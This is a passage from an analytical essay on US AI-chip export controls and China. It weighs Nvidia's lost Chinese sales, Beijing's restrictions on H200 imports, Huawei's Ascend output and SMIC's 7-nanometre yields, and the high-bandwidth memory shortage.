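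John Moolenaar (2025), who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, proposed in a letter to Lutnick that the US sell only chips marginally better than the best China can make in commercial quantities, with a yearly review. He would also cap China's total compute, including what it makes itself, at 10 percent of America's. By the estimates given earlier, which put the American advantage at five to seven times, China is already above that cap, so Washington could approve no sales until American compute had grown further.

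A chip good enough to keep Chinese developers away from Huawei also helps them build better models. When Patel pressed this point, Huang said that Chinese companies prefer Nvidia chips because they are easier to program, and accepted that selling them means sending China compute. If China depended on American chips, Washington might later gain leverage by threatening to stop the supply. But ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* asks how dependent China would be willing to become, and whether Washington could ever use that dependence.

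### Lock-in against a state-backed buyer

OODA Loop's *China Tells Tech Giants to Halt Nvidia H20 Orders* reports that Beijing ordered companies to stop buying the H20 after Lutnick made a remark that some Chinese leaders called insulting. Beijing later told technology companies to reserve Nvidia hardware for their operations abroad, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). Nvidia had 66 percent of the Chinese market for AI chips in 2024, and Huang says its share has since fallen to zero.

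American restrictions caused much of that fall, so it doesn't prove that lock-in failed. The H200 is a better test, because Washington had approved sales. Chinese companies placed orders, but conflicting American and Chinese rules held up the chips at customs, and none had shipped by the time of Tom's Hardware's report. The companies evidently still wanted Nvidia chips, so lock-in had worked on them, but they couldn't overrule their government.

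DeepSeek's V4 model shows how far a Chinese developer can move toward Huawei's chips. DeepSeek released a preview on 24 April 2026, the same month that Huang warned of a launch on Huawei chips. It had given Huawei, but not Nvidia or AMD, early access so that Huawei could tune its software. Chow and Chen report that Huawei's newest Ascend chips supported V4 on the day it was released through CANN, Huawei's counterpart to CUDA. Alibaba and Tencent offered the model on their clouds within hours, and the price of Huawei's Ascend 950PR rose by about 20 percent.

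But V4 still runs on American chips. DeepSeek tested its method of spreading experts across chips on both Nvidia and Huawei hardware, according to its technical report, as described in *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips* (Cheng, 2026). SemiAnalysis tracked the model's first six weeks in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance*. One of Nvidia's own software packages ran V4 badly, and SemiAnalysis had to repair some of the code. AMD's software also ran poorly in the first few days, but AMD's engineers greatly improved its performance within a month.

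That suggests an early start with Huawei puts American chips behind for only weeks, which makes Huang's fear look exaggerated. It also weakens his remedy, because if skilled engineers can adapt a leading model to different chips in a month, selling Nvidia chips to China will not keep its best developers using them for long. Huang's argument is stronger for customers without such engineers, who will buy whatever works without modification.

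Training a model is harder to move off Nvidia chips than running a finished one. In 2025 DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run for its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, even with Huawei engineers on site, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. DeepSeek blamed unstable performance, slow links between chips and gaps in Huawei's CANN software, and went back to Nvidia for training.

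Huawei says its chips were used for part of the training of V4-Flash, the lightweight version of DeepSeek's V4, according to Baptista. DeepSeek has not said whether it also used Nvidia chips. A senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained V4 in China on Nvidia's most advanced chips, but Reuters could not learn how the official knew.

A group that included Huawei later used at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips to post-train the larger V4-Pro, which means adjusting the model's behaviour after it has learned from text. Tom's Hardware calls this a genuine result for Huawei, but the group did not say how long the work took or how efficiently the chips ran. Pre-training V4-Pro was a far larger job, involving more than 32 trillion tokens, or fragments of text.

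Chinese labs still have good reasons to train on Nvidia chips, but many of them are faults in Huawei's products, which Huawei can fix. Huawei's CANN software now has more than four million developers, by one estimate, though Nvidia's CUDA has a much larger base.

### More chips in place of better ones

Huang also argued that withholding the best chips achieves little, because China has plenty of electricity and could run "4x, 10x, as many" weaker chips in parallel. Kumar similarly argues that advanced chips only reduce the cost of AI, because a developer needs fewer of them and less power.

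Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them. It uses 384 Ascend 910C chips, each about a third as powerful as an Nvidia Blackwell. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, the system has almost twice the computing power of Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 rack, 2.1 times the memory bandwidth (the rate at which memory can supply data) and more than 3.6 times the memory.

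It also uses about 2.5 times as much energy for the same amount of computing, according to *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* by Rhodium Group, a research firm. Rhodium estimates that by 2030 China will have enough electricity for 280 gigawatts of data centres with American hardware. With Huawei's chips, the same electricity would provide as much computing as about 110 gigawatts of American hardware. Rhodium judges that this would still be enough to match America's total compute, so Huang appears to be right about electricity.

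ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* imagines two countries with 2 million H100-equivalents each. One has about 1.55 million chips, many of them powerful, while the other has about 7 million, most of them weak. ChinaTalk argues that only the country with the powerful chips could train the next generation of leading models, for three reasons:

- **Precision:** Newer chips can calculate with 4-bit numbers, which roughly doubles their speed. Many older ones cannot.
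- **Memory bandwidth:** A chip often waits for data when running a model. The Ascend 910C's memory delivers 3.2 terabytes a second, compared with 8 for Blackwell and over 22 for Vera Rubin.
- **Links between chips:** Data moves more slowly between chips than within them. Eight Blackwell B200s can read from their own memory at a combined 64 terabytes a second but exchange data at only 14.4.

Huawei has partly dealt with the precision problem, since the Ascend 950 can use 4-bit numbers. Memory bandwidth is also less of an obstacle than the figures for single chips suggest, because CloudMatrix has at least as much bandwidth per unit of computing power as Nvidia's rack. Slow links between chips are a more serious problem. DeepSeek partly blamed them for its failed training runs, and training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, far more than the 384 in CloudMatrix. In *Do Not Underestimate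 Jensen Huang’s Judgment*, Liao accepts most of ChinaTalk's argument but thinks larger networks and shared memory could make weak chips useful when combined.

Even perfect links between chips would leave China short of them. Huang told Patel that Huawei had shipped "millions" in its latest record year, whereas Epoch AI estimates that it made 800,000 Ascends in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. The 2026 output amounts to about 880,000 H100-equivalents, against 23 million for Nvidia. To match Nvidia with chips of the same average quality, Huawei would have to make about 39 million, 26 times its 2026 output.

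Using more chips also takes more high-bandwidth memory, which is already Huawei's bottleneck. CloudMatrix needs roughly twice as much memory as Nvidia's rack for each unit of computing power. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly threefold in 2026 to ninefold in 2028.

Kumar's argument about cost has the same weakness. Epoch AI estimates that a B300 delivers about 3.4 times as much computing power per dollar as Huawei's Ascend 950DT. Beijing could afford to pay that much more, but only for chips that Huawei can make.

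### What the lost market costs Nvidia

Nvidia earned $115.8 billion in revenue in the quarter to 25 October 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). It forecasts $130 billion for the next quarter, assuming no sales of data-centre computing chips in China. Demand still exceeds what Nvidia can supply, and it has committed $390 billion to future components and manufacturing capacity. While the shortage lasts, much of what Nvidia sold to China would otherwise go to other customers, so losing the Chinese market costs it far less than the size of Chinese demand suggests.

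Nvidia also has plenty of money for research. Its accounts for the fiscal year that ended in January 2026 show operating expenses of $16.7 billion, less than 8 percent of its revenue. That figure includes research but excludes pay in shares and some other items. In the October quarter alone, Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to shareholders, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026).

ITIF warned about lost research money in 2025, citing the $5.5 billion that Nvidia expected to lose from the restrictions on the H20. Nvidia's revenue still grew by 65 percent that fiscal year. Morgan Stanley expects the whole Chinese market for AI chips to reach $67 billion a year by 2030, an amount Nvidia now earns in less than eight weeks.

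Losing Chinese customers could matter much more to Nvidia later than it does now. Huang expects shortages of manufacturing capacity to last only two or three years. If demand elsewhere then weakened, Nvidia would have chips to spare and large purchase commitments to meet.

Huawei expects its revenue from AI chips to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, money it can spend on research to compete with Nvidia. But Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei's production of its main AI chip will fall short of demand. As long as Huawei can sell every chip it makes, Nvidia's sales in China would take little business from Huawei and would mostly add to China's compute.

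## China's drive for self-sufficiency and whether the controls speed it up

Chinese companies buy Huawei's chips partly because the United States restricts sales of better ones and partly because their own government wants them to. Critics of the controls think the US restrictions are the main reason. They argue that cutting off Nvidia guaranteed Chinese chipmakers a market, and so brought forward the day when China needs no American chips and the controls lose their effect.

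### Beijing's position

China's government worried about relying on foreign technology before the controls began. In *Speech at the Work Conference for Cybersecurity and Informatization*, President Xi (2016) called foreign control of core technology China's "greatest hidden danger". He compared an internet company that depends on foreign components to a house that is built on someone else's foundation and might collapse in the first storm. He also welcomed foreign internet companies that obeyed Chinese law, and Chinese data centres kept buying Nvidia chips for years afterwards.

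Beijing also regards the controls as unjustified. When Washington announced its rule on remote access in November 2026, the foreign ministry accused it of stretching national security to suppress Chinese high-tech industry, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The ministry also objected to "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning the United States applies its law to trade between China and other countries. *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and said the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed.

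Beijing's complaint about jurisdiction has some basis, since the foreign direct product rule covers goods that never cross an American border. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) also quotes the Chinese embassy in Washington as saying that supply chains result from market forces and the choices of businesses. That argument is weaker, because Beijing has itself stopped Chinese businesses from buying American chips they had chosen.

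Beijing did so because it expects dependence to do more harm later than a shortage does now. It fears that Chinese developers will become "addicted", as Lutnick hoped, because a future cut-off would then hurt them more. American policy is also hard to predict. In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, Chen Hong of East China Normal University attributes the November rule to domestic political pressure and power struggles between American departments. A buyer who believes that will not want to rely on American licences, even generous ones.

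### State funds and rules for buyers

China founded its two largest foundries, Hua Hong in the 1990s and SMIC in 2000. In 2014 it set a goal of leading the world in every major part of the chip industry by 2030, according to Chan (2026), a Brookings fellow who testified to the House select committee on China.

China's national chip fund, or "Big Fund", raised 138.7 billion yuan in 2014, 204.1 billion in 2019 and 344 billion ($47.5 billion) in 2024 (Fortune, 2024). The finance ministry holds the largest stake in the 2024 fund, and state-owned banks and investment firms linked to local governments hold others. Local governments also started their own funds. A 2018 white paper from METI, Japan's economy ministry, put their budgets at about 333 billion yuan in 2017. Together with the first national fund, that makes about 470 billion yuan before the United States began its clampdown in 2018, which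 is more than the 2024 fund raised. The early money did not always produce working factories, and Fortune mentions notable failures and corruption scandals.

The Communist Party made the effort a higher priority in October 2025. Its *Proposal of the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party* (2025), which sets priorities for the 2026–2030 five-year plan, promises "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in integrated circuits and several other technologies. The South China Morning Post reported that the Party had not made technological self-reliance a major goal of a five-year plan for at least a decade.

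The Party's proposal promises more government purchases of products developed in China, because new factories need customers as well as funding. Companies that build chip factories must now show that at least half of their equipment comes from Chinese suppliers, and Beijing eventually wants them to use only Chinese equipment, according to The Decoder's *Despite Trump's approval, China slows Nvidia chip imports to protect domestic industry*. The requirement guarantees customers for Chinese toolmakers such as Naura, whose revenue had already grown by 30 percent in the first half of 2025.

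### What Beijing did about the H20 and H200

Beijing has given most of its instructions about Nvidia chips in private meetings with companies and has changed them several times. It effectively blocked the H20 from about August 2025. When President Trump allowed sales of the much stronger H200 that December, Chinese companies ordered more than two million, at about $27,000 each. Nvidia had 700,000 in stock, according to Asia Financial's *China Puts Strict Curbs on Purchases of Nvidia’s H200 Chips*.

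In early January 2026, Chinese officials told companies to pause their H200 orders. They considered requiring every H200 buyer to also buy a certain share of Chinese chips. A week later, they told companies not to buy H200s unless necessary and told customs officers not to let the chips in. They did not define "necessary". The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026) suggests they did this deliberately so they could relax the policy if Chinese AI models fell too far behind.

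Within weeks, Beijing made exceptions for the largest companies. During a visit by Huang, it approved purchases of more than 400,000 H200s by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, according to anonymous sources cited in MPost's *China Clears Major Tech Firms To Buy Over 400K Nvidia H200 Chips* (2026). But Tom's Hardware explains that none had arrived by May because Washington required buyers to use the chips inside China, while Beijing wanted them used abroad.

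In July Beijing prepared a smaller exception, which also covered DeepSeek. Each company had to say how many H200s it wanted and why Chinese chips could not meet its needs. The total might be fewer than 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Analysts told Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, that Beijing wanted to relieve a shortage of chips for training while Chinese manufacturers developed better ones.

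The first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. Washington had licensed up to 100,000 for each company, but most of them had to stay outside mainland China (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). In the quarter to 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper-generation products, which include the H200. At January's price, that would be roughly 90,000 chips. Nvidia then stopped shipping them, and its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, did not explain why, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* notes that Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, so a lack of American permission does not seem to have been the main obstacle.

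In November about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were held up in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports, according to two people quoted in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several big internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output, Beijing was holding back as much computing power as Huawei makes in about eight months.

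This policy raises costs for Chinese companies. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. That is over $110,000 per chip, including its share of the server.

Protecting Huawei may not be Beijing's only motive. Reva Goujon of Rhodium Group told Reuters in January that Beijing was testing what larger concessions it could win from Washington. Beijing has also raised cybersecurity concerns and planned to keep H200s out of the armed forces, government agencies, state-owned enterprises and critical infrastructure. If bargaining was the main motive, a better offer from Washington might still open the Chinese market. But Beijing was still keeping out the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong ten months later, when Chinese companies badly needed computing power, which counts against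 that possibility.

### The case that the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking

Chinese chip sales have grown quickly since 2022, but that alone does not show that the controls caused the growth. China had been building a chip industry for decades and would have continued without them. Judging the controls' effect requires comparing what China makes now with what it would have made otherwise, which nobody can observe.

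Chan argues that American policy accelerated China's drive for self-sufficiency in two stages. The first Trump administration stopped Huawei from using TSMC and kept EUV machines out of China, and the Biden administration added controls in 2022 and 2023. Chinese leaders responded by trying to replace the entire supply chain. Caixin Global (2025) also dates the stronger push for self-reliance to the American restrictions that began in 2018. According to CSIS, the Chinese government had concentrated on manufacturing because it assumed it could keep using western technology, but it now spends heavily on chip research as well.

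Huawei is the clearest example of the controls' effects. It had no commercial reason to leave TSMC for SMIC, whose production processes were worse. When Washington forced it to switch, SMIC gained a large customer with excellent engineers and a strong reason to help it improve. CSIS reports that Huawei's Pura 70 phone contains 33 components from China and only five from elsewhere. The restrictions helped Chinese factories, but Huawei, China's best chip designer, would probably have sold more and better chips if it had been able to stay with TSMC.

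Market shares also suggest that the controls have sped up China's drive for self-sufficiency. Before 2023, Nvidia had at least 90 percent of the Chinese market for AI chips, despite eight years of state chip funds. In 2025 Chinese companies had 41 percent, about half of it Huawei's, according to figures from the research firm IDC that Chan cites. Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, plans to deliver 500,000 AI chips in 2026. A Shanghai government investor has backed Biren, another Chinese designer, to replace the Nvidia and AMD chips that Washington restricts.

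However, a Chinese company's market share rises when its main competitor has to leave, even if the Chinese company makes no more chips than it otherwise would have. Huang's statement that Nvidia's share had fallen to zero is also out of date. Nvidia's $2.4 billion of sales in the quarter to October was not far below the $3 billion that Huawei expects to earn from AI chips in an average quarter of 2026.

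Revenue is also weak evidence. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to grow by 60 percent in 2026, but Nvidia's revenue roughly doubled over a similar period, almost entirely from sales outside China. Any company with AI chips to sell would have grown during the AI boom, and part of Huawei's growth comes from higher prices.

### The case that China would have done it anyway

The state chip funds are the best evidence that China's drive for self-sufficiency did not depend on US controls. The second national fund was 47 percent larger than the first. If the third had grown in the same proportion, it would have raised about 300 billion yuan, but it raised 344 billion. On that crude measure, the controls of 2022 and 2023 added about 15 percent to the fund. The true effect could be larger, because China launched the second fund in 2019, after the first American restrictions, and its growth may have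 been partly a response to them. The effect could also be zero, since the AI boom would have made chips more attractive to any government.

Beijing refused the H200 after Washington allowed its sale, and so went on protecting Huawei's market, as IFP had predicted. This is a stronger objection to the critics' claim that the controls created that protection.

Critics can reply that Beijing refused the chips because it had learned from earlier controls not to rely on American suppliers. Xi's speech shows that Beijing already had this fear in 2016, but Chinese companies went on filling their data centres with Nvidia chips. On this view, the controls turned a long-standing worry into a policy that Beijing enforces at customs, and one year of looser licensing was not enough to reverse it.

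The reply is plausible, but it weakens the case for relaxing the controls. The H200 episode shows that US approval of sales is no longer enough to get large numbers of chips into China. Even if the controls did speed up China's drive for self-sufficiency, lifting them now would not necessarily slow it.

Chinese companies would still buy American chips if both governments let them. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500 cards, worth over $35 billion, according to *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* in The Indian Express. The card is a weaker workstation product that American rules allow Nvidia to sell. The companies want it mainly to run finished models, a task for which Beijing has asked them to use Chinese chips. Nvidia has warned partners that it may fill only 5 to 10 percent of the orders. So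 American or Chinese restrictions must account for much of the demand for Huawei's chips.

### Why controls on chips and on machines work differently

Controls on AI chips increase the demand for Chinese ones. Controls on chipmaking machines limit how many Chinese factories can make. Arguments about whether "the controls" help China often mix these effects. In any given year, roughly,

Chinese AI chips sold = the smaller of (chips buyers want from Chinese makers, chips Chinese factories can make)

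An example with invented numbers can illustrate how the controls on chips and on chipmaking machines interact. In it, buyers would want only 0.5 million Chinese chips a year if they could freely buy Nvidia's, and 3 million if they could not. Chinese factories could make 2 million a year with unrestricted access to foreign machines, and 1 million without it.

| US policy | Chinese chips wanted | Chinese chips factories can make | Chinese chips sold |
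|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 0.5 million | 2 million | 0.5 million |
| Controls on chips only | 3 million | 2 million | 2 million |
| Controls on machines only | 0.5 million | 1 million | 0.5 million |
| Controls on both | 3 million | 1 million | 1 million |

In this example, controlling both chips and machines doubles China's output compared with no controls, as critics would expect. But supporters would expect the other result, which is that adding machine controls when chips are already controlled halves output.

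The result changes if Beijing would have reserved part of the market for Chinese makers anyway. For example, if it had guaranteed demand for 1.5 million Chinese chips even with Nvidia's freely available, China would sell 1.5 million without any controls and 1 million with both kinds, so the controls as a whole would slow it down. The controls on chips would not increase Chinese sales, because the factories could not meet even the demand that Beijing had created. Much of the dispute is therefore about how much of the market Beijing would have reserved without the controls.

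In 2026, China's demand for AI chips appears to exceed what its factories can make. Huawei cannot make enough chips for its customers, and the price of its Ascend 950PR has risen. Chan names manufacturing capacity as the main bottleneck and blames it largely on the restrictions on chipmaking machines. While capacity is limited, more demand raises Huawei's prices but adds few chips in the same year. Sales of American chips to China would not reduce Huawei's output either, unless they were large enough to leave it with unsold chips.

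Over several years, the controls on chips can still raise Chinese chip output, because Huawei and its suppliers can spend the extra income on new factories and research. Knowing they will have customers also makes it easier for them to finance a risky factory. Chan therefore expects the controls to slow Chinese AI in the near term but thinks they may speed up Chinese chipmaking in the medium and long term. How quickly the spending raises output depends on which machines the factories can buy.

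The controls on machines may help Chinese toolmakers for the same reason that controls on chips help Huawei: a factory that could buy from ASML would have little reason to put up with an unproven Chinese machine. SMIC has begun testing a Chinese-made DUV lithography machine, and a laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype EUV machine, though Chan expects commercial use to be years away. The controls can therefore reduce the number of chips China makes for years while speeding up its progress in making the machines. They would help China overall only if its toolmakers caught up so much sooner than they otherwise would have that the gain made up for the lost output. Western limits on the components for such machines make that less likely.

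### What would settle the question

Economists often study such questions by comparing areas that a policy affected with similar ones that it did not:

effect of the controls = change in restricted fields − change in unrestricted fields

*Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) applies this method to patents and finds that American applicants filed 12 to 40 percent fewer patents in China in the restricted fields, relative to other fields. Applications in China from Chinese inventors and non-American foreigners did not fall comparably, although Chinese technology companies filed fewer patents abroad. The restrictions evidently reduced the flow of American technology into China, but patents are a poor guide to how many chips a factory can make.

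The same method would be harder to apply to chip production, because the technologies Washington restricts are the most important ones, and Beijing also spends the most on them. If Chinese output grew faster in restricted fields, the difference could come from the controls or from the chip funds. Researchers would need records of what Beijing and Chinese companies had planned to build before each American restriction to see which factories and projects changed afterwards.

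The H200s in Hong Kong could test the chip controls more directly. If Beijing let them all in and Huawei's prices and orders held steady, American sales would evidently do little harm to Chinese chipmakers. If prices fell and customers cancelled orders, the lack of American chips must have been helping Huawei. Prices and orders would be better evidence than Huawei's revenue, which depends largely on how many chips its factories can make.

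The best evidence on whether the controls drove the switch to Chinese chipmaking machines would be records of what Chinese chip factories bought, broken down by type of equipment. If the controls drove the switch, the Chinese share should have risen fastest after October 2022 in the types that foreign governments restricted. A similar rise in types that factories could still import would point to Beijing's own policy. The records would have to predate Beijing's requirement that factories buy half of their equipment at home, because that rule raises the Chinese share regardless of the controls.

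## How many AI chips China can make, and when it could make enough

Huawei could not fill its orders in 2026, even those from customers in China. Xu Zhijun, one of its rotating chairmen, admitted this at the company's September conference and said Huawei had no capacity to spare for foreign markets, according to SETN's *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市 專家潑冷水* (2026).

How many Ascend chips Huawei can finish depends on which runs short first, processors or high-bandwidth memory. SMIC makes the newest processors without EUV machines, and much of the memory has come from a stockpile of foreign parts.

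### Printing 7-nanometre chips without EUV

The finest pattern that a lithography machine can print in one exposure is given by

smallest feature = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The smallest feature is half the distance from one line to the next. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the machine can focus, and a wider cone gives a sharper image. The factor k₁ covers everything else, such as the light-sensitive coating and the mask that carries the pattern. In a single exposure, k₁ cannot go below 0.25, and good factories reach about 0.28.

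DUV machines for advanced chips use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. They hold a thin layer of purified water between the lens and the wafer, the silicon disc that the factory later cuts into chips, as Kwang and Lee, in *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*, explain. The water raises the aperture to 1.35, whereas in air it could not exceed 1. EUV light has a wavelength of only 13.5 nanometres, but the mirrors in most EUV machines have an aperture of just 0.33. The formula then gives

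DUV with water: 0.28 × 193 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 40 nanometres

EUV: 0.28 × 13.5 ÷ 0.33 ≈ 11 nanometres

"7-nanometre" is the name of a chip generation, and no part of the chip measures 7 nanometres. The tightest wires in TSMC's first 7-nanometre process repeat about every 40 nanometres, so the smallest feature is about 20 nanometres wide. A single DUV exposure can only print features about twice that size.

Factories work around this by printing a layer in parts. They print every second line, etch those lines into the wafer, coat it again and print the lines in between. Two exposures can reduce 40 nanometres to 20, and four can in principle reach 10. TSMC also made its first 7-nanometre chips without EUV.

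The extra exposures slow production, since a wafer has to go through the machine four times for a layer that needs four exposures, with etching and coating in between. They also lower the yield, the share of chips that work, because each pattern has to line up with the previous one to within a few nanometres and every step can add a defect. If each extra step ruined 1 percent of the chips, thirty extra steps would ruin about a quarter of them.

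An industry official quoted in The Korea Herald's *Why China's EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade* said the economics of repeated exposure "simply don't work". That is true for a company that has to compete on price, but SMIC has state support and a customer that cannot use TSMC. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis report, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) judge that an ASML machine still sold to China can print 7-nanometre chips, and probably finer ones if the owner ignores the cost.

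SMIC still cannot pack transistors as tightly as TSMC. Epoch AI estimates that SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips. It expects SMIC's next process to increase density by only about 20 percent and sees no way for SMIC to get beyond the 5-nanometre class before the end of the decade. China can still make AI chips without EUV, but Huawei gets about half as many transistors in the same area as Nvidia does with Rubin.

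### From wafers to processors

A factory's output of chips is

chips = wafers × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per chip

A die is a piece of silicon cut from a wafer. Huawei's Ascend 950 joins two processor dies of about 400 square millimetres each.

Yield falls steeply as dies get larger, because a single defect can ruin a die of any size. If defects fall at random, the yield is e^(−*D* × *A*), where *D* is the number of defects per unit of area and *A* is the area of the die. Epoch AI gives the example of a Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimetres with an assumed yield of 70 percent, which implies about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. The same rate of defects gives these results for a standard 300-millimetre wafer:

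| Die | Area (mm²) | Dies per wafer | Yield | Working dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei phone chip | 137 | 459 | 70% | 321 |
| Ascend 950 | 400 | 143 | 35% | 50 |
| Ascend 910C | 665 | 80 | 18% | 14 |
| Near the largest printable die | 800 | 65 | 12% | 8 |

This explains why Huawei's planned Ascend 950 has less total processing performance than the older 910C. McGuire takes the drop as a sign that SMIC was struggling and that TSMC had made most or all of the 910C's dies. Moving to smaller dies gives Huawei more than three times as many working dies from each wafer, and about twice as much working silicon.

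The 35 percent yield is a rough figure, because designers can raise it by switching off a faulty part of a die and selling the rest. But it is consistent with *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025), which reports yields below 50 percent for SMIC's 7-nanometre process and 90 percent for TSMC's.

If SMIC gives the Ascend 950 5,000 wafers a month, or 60,000 a year, then

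60,000 × 143 × 0.35 ÷ 2 ≈ 1.5 million chips

That equals Epoch AI's central estimate of how many Ascend chips Huawei will make in 2026. With TSMC's yield, the same wafers would produce 3.9 million.

SMIC can make far more than 5,000 advanced wafers a month, though estimates of its capacity differ widely. Patel and colleagues put its capacity at 7 nanometres and below at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and call these figures conservative. Tom's Hardware describes a plan to raise capacity fivefold to 100,000, which implies that it starts at only about 20,000. The 5,000 wafers for Huawei's AI chips would take up 8 percent of SMIC's advanced capacity if the total is 60,000, and 25 percent if it is 20,000. The rest also has to cover phone processors and other companies' chips.

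If SMIC used all 60,000 wafers a month for Ascend 950s, it could make enough processors for 18 million chips a year. Those chips would be equivalent to about 9 million H100s, roughly 40 percent of Nvidia's 2026 output. Beijing has good reason to want that many, so a shortage of processors cannot be the main thing holding Huawei back unless SMIC's capacity or yield is much lower than estimated here.

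### Why memory may be the tighter limit

A stack of high-bandwidth memory consists of eight or more dies joined by thousands of vertical wires, and one bad layer can ruin the whole stack. An Ascend 910C needs eight 16-gigabyte stacks for its 128 gigabytes of memory.

Chinese companies bought about 13 million foreign stacks of high-bandwidth memory before the United States restricted them, enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's 910C chips. Samsung shipped 7 million of these stacks in the month between BIS announcing the control in December 2024 and the control taking full effect, according to Patel and colleagues. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up what remains in 2026.

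After that, Huawei will depend mainly on CXMT, China's largest memory maker. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They thought SMIC could supply processors for more than 5 million 910Cs. On those figures, Huawei would have memory for only about one in twenty of those processors.

In trade talks, Beijing's negotiators asked for looser controls on high-bandwidth memory, but not for access to TSMC or to lithography machines. The request could have been tactical, since Washington was more likely to give way on memory than on EUV lithography, but it suggests that Chinese officials regard memory as the more urgent problem.

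Huawei has partly got round the shortage by designing a chip that doesn't need this kind of memory. Epoch AI thinks the Ascend 950PR uses something close to the ordinary memory in phones and laptops, which CXMT already makes in quantity. The 950PR's memory delivers 1.6 terabytes a second, half the 910C's rate. That is adequate for processing a user's question, because the chip can handle many words at once and spends most of its time on arithmetic. Generating the answer is slower, because the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory again for each new piece of text. Huawei has the 950DT for that work, with the same processor and faster memory.

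The table shows how Epoch AI arrives at 1.5 million chips for 2026. The last column multiplies each number by the chip's speed relative to an H100. It adds up to slightly less than Epoch AI's total of 880,000 because of rounding.

| Chip | Source of memory | Number in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Ordinary memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign stacks stockpiled or smuggled earlier | 430,000 | 330,000 |
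| Ascend 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Stacks smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |

More than 40% of this computing power depends on foreign memory. Chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory supply only about 120,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.5% of Nvidia's output.

Even that may be too optimistic. In late November, Downing (2026) reported in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese maker was yet producing high-bandwidth memory in volume. Huawei sells its memory under its own brand names and has not said who makes it. CNews' *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ* (2026), citing Reuters, adds that Chinese companies have been buying foreign memory stacks on the grey market. If Huawei has an undisclosed Chinese supplier, the memory shortage may ease sooner than outsiders expect, but if the memory is foreign,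 chip production could fall when the supply runs out.

Prices also point to a shortage. By September, Huawei had raised the price of the 950DT to more than 250,000 yuan ($37,000), and the older 910C cost over 110,000 yuan, up from about 90,000 at the start of the year. Strong demand would raise prices too, but Reuters' sources blamed the cost of memory. The increase also makes Huawei's chips a worse bargain. Epoch AI had calculated that Nvidia's B300 gives 3.4 times as much computing power per dollar as the 950DT, assuming the 950DT cost about $20,000. At the new price, the B300 gives more than six times as much.

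SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to devote 30,000 wafers a month to high-bandwidth memory by the end of 2026, up from 5,000 a year earlier, and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Using those figures, Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's advantage in usable memory will shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. But Nvidia will also get much more computing power out of each gigabyte, so Huawei would still make only about 1 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2028 if it relied on Chinese memory alone.

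Smuggling memory could not bring Huawei's output close to Nvidia's. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as Chinese makers supplied in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would rise to only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

### How the estimates compare

The best-known estimates all put Huawei's 2026 output at a few percent of Nvidia's or of America's, but they measure different things.

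| Estimate for 2026 | Huawei | Compared with | Huawei's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, median case | 1 million chips | Nvidia, 6.75 million chips | Under 3% |
| McGuire, high case | 2 million chips | Nvidia, 6.75 million chips | About 4% |
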